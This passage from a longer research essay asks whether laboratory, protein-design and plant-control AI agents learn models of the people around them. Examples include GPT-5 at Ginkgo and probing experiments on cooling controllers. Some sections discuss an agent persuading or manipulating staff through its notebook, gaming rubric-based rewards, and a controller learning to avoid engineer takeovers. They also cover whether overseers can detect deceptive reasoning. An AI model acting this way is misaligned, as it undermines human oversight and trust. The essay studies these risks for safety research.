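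GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times and used the remaining wells for standards and controls. A validation program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Ginkgo's robots in Boston then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results as a data file, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

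| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| First | 146 | No example recipes or earlier results, only what GPT-5 already knew |
| Second | 32 | The first round's results |
| Third | 64 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Fourth | 48 | Improved lysate and DNA, internet access, a computer, a rival team's paper, more detailed measurements |
| Fifth | 62 | No major change |
| Sixth | 128 | Designs selected with a rubric written by experts |

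The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of that saving. The cost of a litre of mixture (the cost per gram multiplied by the grams made per litre) fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. The chemicals that GPT-5 could vary account for only about $65 of the difference. Nearly all the rest came from using less lysate and DNA, and the robots' standard protocol fixed those amounts for every well. The new recipe yielded 27 percent more protein from the smaller amounts, but Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and the DNA in the meantime.

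The largest jump came in the fourth round, when so many things changed at once that no single cause stands out. Smith and colleagues compare their result with the other team's published figures, but running a conventional optimiser on the same robots would have helped. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein in one system, and that improving the protocol and handling the ingredients needed human oversight.

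GPT-5's prior knowledge clearly helped. Before it had access to the rival team's paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made that team's recipe cheap, including ribose and potassium phosphate. A Bayesian optimiser, by contrast, can only suggest ingredients from the list it is given.

### What a notebook entry can get done

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' programs, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also read what GPT-5 wrote. In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the variation among the four copies of a mixture, which exceeded 40 percent in places. Staff then diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others, and the typical variation on a plate fell to 17 percent. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the researchers asked it to rank them. They then bought the ones they could find for sale.

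An agent in this position can therefore get a better laboratory by writing a convincing request. The tokamak agents could not improve their equipment this way, because setting a coil voltage does not persuade anyone to install a better coil. Knowing what a laboratory manager finds convincing thus has positive value, in the sense used for the pre-cooling plant, and a language model already knows a good deal about it. Nothing in the account suggests that GPT-5 wrote its requests to persuade rather than inform, and several of the ingredients it asked for ended up in the best recipes. But an agent could send a manipulative request through the same notebook as an honest, useful one.

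Reviewers also influenced the selection of designs. The researchers had GPT-5 produce about twice as many designs as they needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, critiqued and scored the designs. In the last round, GPT-5's reasoning was graded against the rubric for thorough analysis and variety. The critic's scores were not obviously useful, since top mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

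This selection could not teach GPT-5 to please the graders, because its weights did not change. But Smith and colleagues note that their laboratory produces enough data to support RL. If engineers rewarded the rubric score, which is immediate and free, instead of the measured cost of the protein, the agent would learn what experts like to read in a justification. It would then resemble Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner, even though the laboratory is full of accurate instruments.

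GPT-5 also received traces of people that a numerical optimiser could not have interpreted. From the fourth round on, its data included ingredient lot numbers and actual incubation times, which reached 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. A language model already has general information about how laboratories are shared and what keeps their users busy, so it could connect a run of long incubations with people's schedules at the first attempt. That might not make the protein cheaper, though, because the reason for a long incubation probably adds little once the incubation time is known, much as the schedule added little to a good load sensor.

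Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had replaced the required volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The researchers tightened the validation program to reject such designs. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

### Proteins from GPT-6

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of more ambitious designs. GPT-6.2 had to invent small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target protein, using only reasoning and general-purpose code. Researchers could specify in plain language where the protein should attach and how many coils it should have.

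*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the stages of the process. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes. A specialist model then worked out a sequence of amino acids for each shape, and two more specialist models filtered the candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) attached to their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35.

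A second round of tests gave the models a different task, rewriting the sequences of existing proteins, so this was not a closed loop like Ginkgo's. People chose the targets and ran the tests, but modeling those people would have done little to improve the designs, because success depended on whether the protein attached. Here, unlike at Ginkgo, the models had extensive knowledge of people that was almost useless for the task.

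### What further training does to old knowledge

GPT-5 learned from Ginkgo's results only by receiving them as input. *LabEvolver* (2026), another laboratory agent, also works without further training and stores practical experience to consult later. Neither method removes anything the language model already knew, and the stored experience can add to that knowledge if it includes what the staff tend to object to.

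Other developers do change the weights. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by further training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. One might hope that enough training on chemistry would eventually displace what a model has learned about people.

There is no strong reason to expect a language model to lose its knowledge of humans when it is trained on laboratory work. Training adjusts a weight when doing so improves the score on the current task, and forgetting how flattery works does not improve protein yields. The model would lose that knowledge only by accident, if training changed weights that the knowledge also depended on.

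Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, at MIT, measured this kind of accident in 2025 by training language models on new tasks, such as mathematics, science questions and tool use, and then testing their other abilities. Models trained with RL forgot considerably less than models trained to imitate correct answers, even when both did equally well on the new task.

A made-up example shows the likely reason. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly half the time, using method A in 40 percent of attempts and method B in 10 percent. RL strengthens correct answers the model already gives, so it might end up using A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Imitation of worked examples that all use method B would take it to B every time. Both versions now score perfectly. The distance each has moved from the original model is

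Σ *p*_new log₂(*p*_new / *p*_old)

summed over the possible answers, a quantity called the KL divergence. It comes to 1 bit for the RL version and 3.3 bits for the imitator. In the MIT experiments, the further a model had moved on the new task, the more it had forgotten elsewhere.

Even knowledge that a model seems to have lost may only be hidden. In 2023, Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues took small networks whose abilities they understood well and trained them further on tasks that discouraged one of those abilities. The networks stopped showing it, but most of the original computation remained under a thin layer of changes. A little more training brought the ability back far faster than a network could have learned it from scratch.

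Neither experiment studied a laboratory agent or its knowledge of people, so the evidence is indirect. The results suggest that an agent like Lila's, trained with RL on experimental results, would keep most of its model of humans. GPT-4b micro probably lost more, because amino acid sequences look nothing like prose, but clumsy writing would be weak evidence that it has forgotten how people behave.

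### Leaving people out of the text

A developer could instead keep the unwanted information out of a model's training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this on information relevant to biological weapons. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which text on the subject had been filtered out. The models trained on filtered data performed much worse than the others on that subject and no worse on unrelated ones.

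The filtered models also largely resisted learning the missing information during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, tended to fail within a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in their input.

So filtering can work, at least in a model of that size and for a topic that is easy to separate from others. Information about people is much harder to separate. For example, "we used ethanol because the safety office objected to methanol" contains information about both chemistry and office politics. A filter strict enough to catch that sentence would also remove much of what makes a methods section useful, including the reasons why experiments failed. The STEM AI proposal, to train only on science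 and engineering, has this difficulty because scientific papers, although they contain less about people than novels do, are written by people trying to convince reviewers.

A narrower filter seems more practical. It could remove texts about persuasion, or about how developers test AI systems, and keep those about the safety office. The agent would still know that people exist and have preferences, but it would have to work out the more dangerous applications of that knowledge for itself. The filter would work only if nobody pasted the missing material into the agent's notebook, and an agent with internet access, such as GPT-5 from the fourth round, could look it up.

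### What starting from scratch would cost

The remaining option is an agent that has never processed human text and learns chemistry by doing it. The obvious precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 15,000 mixtures in the last three rounds, which took two months. At that rate, 4.9 million mixtures would take 53 years. Each mixture is also only a single design, while a game of Go involves a couple of hundred moves.

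Text saves experiments mainly by ruling things out. Suppose there are 20 possible ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, which makes about 95 trillion mixtures. If a chemist, or a model trained on chemists' papers, can identify the four ingredients that matter and fix the others at sensible levels, only 625 mixtures remain, enough to fill about eight plates. A Bayesian optimiser wouldn't try every mixture either, but it would need experiments to find out which ingredients to ignore, and someone would still have had to pick the 20.

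Models trained on molecules instead of prose do very well on narrow tasks, though. OpenAI's protein work included several comparisons with these specialist models. The first two rows come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) and the others from Faisal.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins that attached to their targets | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein around a given feature, on a computer | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
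| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The comparison in the first row is loose, because RFdiffusion's figure comes from its original paper rather than a test alongside GPT-6.2. The second and third rows are for OpenAI's unreleased internal models. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the public structures used in the benchmarks, which could inflate their scores in the computer tests. Even so, a model with no knowledge of people can still be by far the better tool for predicting a protein's shape.

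Specialists like these answer only one type of question, so a person or a language model still has to run the laboratory and decide which question to ask. Nobody appears to have built a general laboratory agent, one that can plan work on an unfamiliar problem, without training it on human text. An agent learns faster by reading than by running experiments, so a company that tried to do without text would fall behind its competitors for years, with no commercial reason to accept the delay. Silver's company might be an exception, since it has the money and the stated aim, but it intends to begin in simulation, and no simulator covers chemistry in general.

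An agent could begin by training offline on recorded experiments. It would then need to run far fewer of its own and might never process a sentence. *LabEvolver* suggests that the long records its agent accumulates could help train scientific world models, and the records from Ginkgo could serve the same purpose. But a language model would have chosen the experiments in those records, and its choices follow chemists' habits. If GPT-5 tried ribose often because chemists often write about it, the new agent would learn much about ribose but very little about whatever chemists have ignored.

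## Detecting people in the data and in the trained agent

A record of experiments contains information about both chemistry and chemists' habits, and an agent trained on it can't easily separate the two. Plant logs have the same problem. Rooms and buildings also contain information about people, because whatever people have arranged or left alone is evidence of what they wanted. Researchers have measured how much can be inferred about people from some of these traces. They can also test whether a trained network has learned this information, but they have mostly used these tests on games.

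### Inferring preferences from an unbroken vase

Alice asks her household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase standing in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice must have crossed the room many times. She has probably been walking around it on purpose, so the robot should too. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. (Rohin Shah is the researcher who debated human models with Garrabrant.)

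The algorithm needs a model of how Alice acts. It assumes that she picks each action with a probability proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's long-run value to her. She therefore nearly always avoids a costly mistake, but chooses almost at random between actions of similar value. Her preferences, θ, are a list of the points she gains or loses for things such as a broken vase. The probability of finding the room in its present state *s*₀ is

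*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(τ | θ)

summed over every history τ that could have led to *s*₀. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of Alice's actions and of their results. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes *s*₀ most likely, while favouring small values.

Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, and one of them goes over the vase and breaks it. If a broken vase costs her *w* points, she takes the safe route with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)). The chance that the vase is still intact is then:

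| | After one crossing | After ten crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't care (*w* = 0) | 50% | 0.1% |
| Alice cares (*w* = 3) | 95% | 62% |

After one crossing, an intact vase is only about twice as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't, but after ten crossings it is about 630 times as likely. If neither route goes near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares, so its condition is not evidence of what she wants. Shah and colleagues tested a room like this, and the robot broke the vase. The robot did better when the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started, because from some starting points she would have had to avoid the vase.

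In another test, a toy train ran around a track. The algorithm learned that Alice didn't want the train broken, but it put no value on the train's position, because her wishes didn't help explain it. In a third test, the algorithm found two apples in a basket near some trees and inferred that Alice wanted apples picked. It became less sure of this when told that she had been there for 100 steps, because someone keen on apples would have picked more than two in that time.

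The same reasoning could apply to a plant. If a pump has never run above 80 percent of its speed in three years, the engineers may have been protecting it, or it may be unable to go any faster. To tell which, an algorithm needs information about what the pump can do and that somebody was choosing its speed. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm both kinds of information. They specified that a person had acted before the robot arrived, and supplied the exact rules of the environment and a list of features the person might care about. An ordinary plant controller starts with none of this, so it would not infer from an intact vase that someone had avoided breaking it.

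Considering every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trains networks to estimate the previous action and state, then uses them to simulate backwards from what the agent observed. From a single snapshot of a simulated running robot balanced on its front leg, the agent learned to balance fairly well. Given ten snapshots of the robot running backwards, it scored 7,917, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the real reward.

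A much cruder method, which rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshots, earned 12,829 points on the same task but failed completely at balancing a pole. The snapshots also came from other trained agents, not people. Lindner and colleagues point out that many people shape a real environment at once, while their algorithm assumes only one person did.

### Chemists' habits

The A-Lab's recipe software learned from published procedures, so it presumably picked up chemists' habits along with their knowledge. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) measured such habits for one family of crystals, metal oxides that form around organic molecules called amines. The most popular 17 percent of the 415 amines appeared in 79 percent of the 5,010 reported structures.

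Jia and colleagues tested whether price or a tendency to form crystals explained why some amines were popular. They chose 55 amines that anyone can buy, found no significant difference in cost between the popular ones and the rest, and tried about ten random recipes for each. At least one recipe produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 others, so the popular amines were chosen mainly because other chemists had used them.

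Laboratory notebooks showed the same tendency in the choice of conditions. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, nearly all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. The random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on reactions that people had chosen and another on random reactions with the same 37 amines. They tested the best model of each kind on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

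| Training data | Reactions | Correct predictions | Successful reactions it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 467 | 69% | 46% |
| Random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

A model that always predicted failure would have been right 63 percent of the time, since 69 of the 110 reactions failed. The model trained on people's choices was barely better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on people's choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

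The test somewhat favours the random data, because its conditions were random too. A further round of experiments gave more even results. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other didn't, and the model trained on people's choices got 16 of 20 right, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made any such predictions, and at least one worked for each amine. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two of the chemists involved, later wrote in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is better than relying on people but isn't the best way to collect data. BCOOLER's engineers had a similar experience when they discarded the records of the plant's fixed rules.

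This influence remains when robots run the experiments, because people still choose which ones to run. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 automated experiments, most of them on reactions that a chemist had already tried without success. Cost and availability also affected which reagents went onto the plates. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls the preference for familiar conditions a rational way to make success likely.

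People's habits can make a model worse even if it doesn't model people. The model trained on the students' reactions had too few examples away from pH 8 to learn what happens there. A faulty pH meter stuck at 8 would have had the same effect, so the model did not need to represent the students.

### Recognising the chemist

Some models may even recognise who did the work. Blevins and Quigley (2025) named *Clever Hans in Chemistry* after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. They wanted to know whether software that predicts a molecule's effect on a protein might be doing something similar.

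They took molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of published drug research, and selected 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules each. An author here mostly stands for a laboratory, since the database doesn't record who designed each molecule. They trained a classifier to predict the author from the molecule's structure. To make the test harder, they never split molecules with the same core structure between the training and test data. The classifier's first guess was right 27 percent of the time, and its first five guesses included a correct author 60 percent of the time. Guessing the most common authors would have scored 0.03 and 0.15 percent.

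A second model then predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. It received the protein's name and the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, but not the molecule's structure. Its score below is the chance that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the model receives besides the protein | Score |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
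| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
| Structure | 0.656 |
| Both author probabilities and structure | 0.658 |

The second model may still have been using chemistry, so its results don't establish that ordinary activity models work mostly by identifying chemists and associating them with particular proteins. The classifier computed the author probabilities from molecular structure, and Blevins and Quigley found that simple probes could recover most of the structural features they tried from those probabilities alone. A molecule that looks like the work of a laboratory known for one type of drug probably also looks like that type of drug.

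The study therefore shows that the data contain information about chemists and that a model could gain by using it, but not that a model given the structure does use it. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on molecules from authors absent from the training data. A large drop in the score would suggest that a model had relied on recognising people, although some drop is likely anyway because new authors also bring new chemistry. Someone could run the same two-stage study on circuits by training a classifier to name the team behind a netlist from its design conventions.

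### Probing a trained agent

A researcher can find out what a particular agent has learned by training a probe on its internal activations. For the night engineer, the researcher would record a controller's activations on several hundred nights, label each night by whether she was on duty, and train a small classifier to predict the label. Most probes are linear and compute only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. Because a linear probe does so little computation, if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in a form that is easy to read.

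A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If the engineer works nine nights in ten, a probe that always outputs "on duty" is right 90 percent of the time. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, where three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks. After the usual training, one agent ended at the same landmark in 99 percent of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without any information from the other agents' networks. The researchers removed such preferences by shuffling the agents' roles during training. Probes on an agent's first hidden layer then correctly predicted another agent's final landmark 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

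The same probes did worse on the 14 numbers that each agent received as input. The network can't have added information to those numbers, but it had put the information about the others' destinations into a more usable form.

A second useful comparison is with an untrained network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a small language model trained only to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million chess games between people. A probe on the model's activations classified players as weak (rated below 1550) or strong (above 2050) with 90.5 percent accuracy. The best probe on a copy with random weights reached 69.3 percent, so only the difference is evidence of learning. *Playing Dumb* (2026) has since used probes and interventions to study how Maia-2, another model trained on people's games, imitates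 players of different strengths.

Karvonen's model learned to estimate players' skill because strong and weak players make different moves. The model isn't an RL agent, but its training resembles offline RL. An agent that learns to copy the recorded actions of a shift of operators would similarly benefit from working out which operator was at the controls.

The closest evidence for agents trained by reward alone comes from a cooking game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a memory to make soup alongside simulated partners. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and others were the reverse. The agent could decide which job its partner did. Its design and reward included nothing specifically for tracking partners, yet probes could read a partner's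 speed from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate as the agent watched the partner work.

The researchers also trained agents that met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign them jobs. Probes on these agents were much less accurate, though their accuracy also improved during an episode. This is roughly what we'd expect from the value of information, because knowing a partner's speed is less useful when the agent can't act on it. But an agent can benefit from information about others without controlling them, as the pre-cooling plant could by knowing a schedule it couldn't change.

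A probe can find information that the agent never uses, and it can miss information that is in another layer or that a different kind of probe would find. In a plant, a probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the night engineer works mostly in winter, a probe for her presence may be detecting the outdoor temperature instead. To check, a researcher would have to compare nights with similar weather and loads, or test the probe after the roster changes.

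### Changing what the network represents

A researcher can test whether an agent uses a representation by altering it and watching what the agent does. A clear example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error and had no separate component for predicting the future. They trained probes on the agent's internal activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

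Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally took the short one. To make it take the longer one, they took the weights that the probe used to recognise "never" and added them to the agent's activations at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they repeated this with the weights of untrained probes. The table gives the share of puzzles that the agent then solved by the long route.

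| Layer altered | Agent's walking route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent clearly uses these representations to choose its moves. But the control results are a reason for caution, because arbitrary changes to a network sometimes produce the expected behaviour by chance.

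Karvonen altered the chess model's estimate of the players' skill. Subtracting the difference between "strong" and "weak" activations cut the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 70 to 12 percent. That drop alone is little evidence, because almost any damage to the model would make it play worse. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won only 17 percent, apparently because it estimated the players' skill as low. Adding the same difference raised that to 43 percent, which is better evidence because damage is unlikely to improve play.

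Someone could try the same with the cooling controller by adding the "on duty" pattern to its activations on a night when the engineer is at home. If the controller then keeps the water below 9 °C, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the controller uses the pattern. The experiment wouldn't establish whether the pattern stands for the engineer, "takeover likely", "warm water is expensive tonight", or something else. Alterations can also have side effects. When Karvonen deleted one pawn from the chess model's internal board, the model's representation of the other pawns became less distinct.

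### Scrambling the pattern and changing the staff

A researcher can also test the controller without access to the network's activations, by replaying recorded data with the human pattern broken and everything else as realistic as possible. For the Monday pattern, she could insert two extra weekend days into the record. If the controller still starts chilling early on the day that would have been Monday, it is following a learned calendar rather than reacting to the load. As a control, she could swap the weather between similar days, because unfamiliar data of any kind may disturb a network.

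The pattern has to be broken in all the affected signals at once. If a habit of the engineer's shows up in both the water temperature and the pump speeds, scrambling only the temperature leaves the habit in the pump speeds and creates readings that no real plant could produce. A replay also can't respond to the controller, so it shows that the controller would choose differently but not whether that choice would use more electricity. Measuring that requires a simulator or a second controller trained on scrambled data from the start.

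Jia and colleagues used a related technique on their chemistry models, removing information about certain features of the amines, such as whether the molecule contains a ring. The model trained on random reactions got worse, so it had been using those features. The model trained on people's choices did not, because its data covered too narrow a range of reactions to show the features' effect.

Finally, a researcher can change the people and watch whether the agent adapts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes the general principle that an observer can work out what an agent is trying to achieve from whether it adapts to changes in its environment. One of its examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, agents that seemed to have learned to collect it ran straight past it to the end of the level.

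Matiisen and colleagues paired each of their landmark agents with two simple programs that always went to the same two landmarks, which left one free. With the agent that nearly always ended at the third landmark, the group covered all three landmarks in 78 percent of episodes when the third was free, but in 5 percent or less when either of the others was free. This agent had learned to fit in with particular partners and could not adjust to new ones. The cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, which had a memory and had trained with many partners, coped well with new partners.

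Moving the cooling controller to a site where the engineer steps in at 11 °C could reveal a similar difference. A controller that has memorised the old habit would keep the water below 9 °C, while one that has learned to work out an engineer's habits would let the water get warmer within a few nights, without retraining. But the new site would also have different pumps and a different climate, which might themselves change the controller's behaviour. It would be cleaner to stay in the same building and wait for a new roster or a four-day week. Even then, the test measures only behaviour, and a controller that doesn't react to new staff may still hold unused information about the old ones.

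### What engineers examine instead

Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for a human variable in a cooling controller or in a plasma, chip-layout or laboratory agent, though a more thorough search might find some. The closest studies, by Jia and colleagues and by Blevins and Quigley, concern models that predict the results of experiments, not agents that choose which experiments to run.

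Engineers who want to understand building controllers have mostly tried to make them readable. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) replaces a heating and cooling controller's learned policy with a decision tree, a chain of simple if-then rules. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) trains policies for building energy systems that are readable from the start. In such a tree, it would be easy to spot a rule that starts a chiller at six on weekdays, or one that keeps the water below 9 °C. But the tree would not show whether the temperature rule protects the equipment or prevents a visit from the engineer.

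*LC-Opt*, the benchmark for liquid cooling, also has language models explain a controller's actions. In one explanation, the language model wrote that a controller's decision about how to divide coolant among three groups of servers "aligns with global decarbonization efforts". That controller's reward covered only the servers' temperatures. The language model had supplied a motive that people might have, so its explanation is poor evidence of what the controller has learned.

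### An experiment on a simulated cooling plant

*LC-Opt* would be a good place to run all four tests. It is an open simulator based on the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Researchers can supply their own data for the servers' workload and the weather. It also includes a conventional rule-based controller, which could run the plant after a takeover. In *LC-Opt*'s own tests, the cooling towers used an average of 237 kilowatts under this controller and 207 under the best learned agents. A takeover would therefore reduce an agent's reward somewhat, even without an added penalty.

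The simulator has no operators, so the experimenter would have to write some. For example, two engineers could be assigned to nights at random. The strict one hands the plant to the rules for the rest of the night if the water leaving the towers passes 28 °C, while the tolerant one waits until 32 °C. The strict one also tests a spare pump at the start of every shift, which briefly raises the power reading. The agent never receives a name or a roster, and it needs a memory to connect the pump test with what happens hours later. Giving it one is realistic, since according to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), building controllers often use past observations or networks with a memory.

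The experimenter would train three groups of agents, perhaps ten in each, because networks that start from different random weights can learn different things.

| Group | Is there a sign of who is on duty? | Does it pay to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that look many hours ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that look a few minutes ahead | Yes | Hardly |
| Agents whose engineers test the pump but never take over | Yes | No |

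A probe would then read each agent's memory an hour after the pump test, before any takeover, and predict who is on duty. Over 1,000 new nights, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, give or take about 1.6 points, so even 55 percent would be a clear result. The experimenter should run the same probe on the current readings and on an untrained network, because any network with a memory, trained or not, may retain some trace of the pump test.

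Next, she would add the "strict" pattern to the agent's memory on the tolerant engineer's nights and check whether the agent keeps the water at a lower temperature. For the replay, she would move the pump tests to the wrong nights. For the change of staff, she would have the tolerant engineer test the pump and the strict one skip the test. An agent that had learned to treat the test as a warning would then be too cautious on half the nights and lose control on many of the others.

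If these agents resemble the cooking agents, the probe will work best in the first group but do better than chance in all three. It would be more interesting if the probe worked in every group but the alteration changed behaviour only in the first. The other agents would then represent who is on duty without acting on it. If an engineer later gave them a longer horizon, they might learn to avoid takeovers unusually fast.

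None of this would distinguish a model of an engineer from a model of a machine. If two automatic safety switches with the same limits and pump tests replaced the engineers, the training data would be identical, and so would the agents. To test for something closer to a model of a mind, the experimenter could add a message that the thermometer reads too high by some amount. The engineers would raise their limits by that amount, but the switches would not. She could train agents on errors of one and three degrees, with engineers on some nights and switches on others, then test them on an error of five degrees. An agent that allowed warmer water only on the engineers' nights, and by about the right amount, would have learned how a person's belief changes their actions, though it could do this just by adding the stated error to the engineers' usual limits.

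## Whether sparse human contact makes an agent safer

Suppose an engineer ran all these tests on her cooling controller and found that it had learned nothing about the staff beyond a weekly rise in the load. She still wouldn't know whether this lack of knowledge made the controller safer. Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah debated that question in February 2021, though they were discussing far more capable systems.

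### What an overseer could hope to see

Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019, when he and Kumar wrote about lost audits and manipulation. He now said that after twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a superintelligent system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But if the system had to model people to do its job, he saw no hope of telling whether it was doing that job honestly or manipulating them.

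If only ten of a physics system's million reasoning steps concern people, an overseer can examine all ten. In a system that writes advertisements, 600,000 of a million steps might concern people. If ten of those are about deceiving its managers, a detector for reasoning about people won't help to find them.

A cooling plant falls in between. Almost every reading in an office building depends partly on people, so a strict detector of human modeling would raise an alarm every Monday when people return to work. A looser one might miss an internal marker for "takeover likely", and the controller needs only that marker to keep the night engineer away. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an older proposal for an AI that may model minds only in approved ways, has the same problem. Its designers would need to reliably detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that people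 partly affect. In the discussion after the 2021 debate, someone suggested counting only the information about people that physics and other background facts don't already supply. Garrabrant thought nobody had yet invented the right measure.

Shah rated systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. He argued that a system's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Garrabrant replied that when people oversee a system's reasoning, they bring the full complexity of being human into the feedback, even if the task is physics. Shah accepted part of this, agreeing that feedback on results can be nearly free of information about people but feedback on how the system reached them can't. He guessed that judging the reasoning as well would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and increase it by about 1 percent in a sales or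 marketing system. He made up these figures, and the starting amounts below are also invented.

| Task | Feedback on results only | Feedback on reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Marketing | 1,000,000 bits | 1,010,000 bits |

Even with full oversight, the physics system gets about a thousandth as much information about people as the marketing system does, so the task matters most, as Shah said. But oversight still increases the physics system's information about people tenfold, which was Garrabrant's concern.

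The tokamak agents learned from feedback on results, which did not show that one of them was straining the machine by using the wrong coils. A far more capable system could get its results by much stranger methods. Garrabrant compared training on results alone to evolution, because the system has to discover for itself how to reason and may end up reasoning in ways people can't follow. Shah thought training this way was not worth giving up oversight of the reasoning.

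Garrabrant and Shah agreed that approaches with and without human models carried different kinds of risk, and neither expected a plan without human models to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted researchers to explore such a plan because he wasn't satisfied with the alternatives. Shah thought a plan built on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one without human models, and he would not have put resources into avoiding them. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, which is roughly what a company does when it trains an agent on a chiller plant.

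### Training only on science and engineering

Hubinger (2020) made the plan more specific in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calling it STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also check that the model never considers anything outside those problems, using transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes, such as probes).

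Hubinger doubted that the check would be enough, because a model that thinks only about permitted things can still build another that thinks about forbidden ones. Suppose engineers ask a STEM AI for a better plant controller, and it designs a learning program. The STEM AI has considered only pumps and algorithms, but once the program is running the plant, it may learn when the night engineer intervenes.

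He saw two possible remedies. One is to prevent the model from containing any internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal. The other is to allow only myopic search processes, which choose each output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. He hoped either would be easier to enforce in a model that doesn't represent people, since modelling an agent may make a system more likely to become an agent itself.

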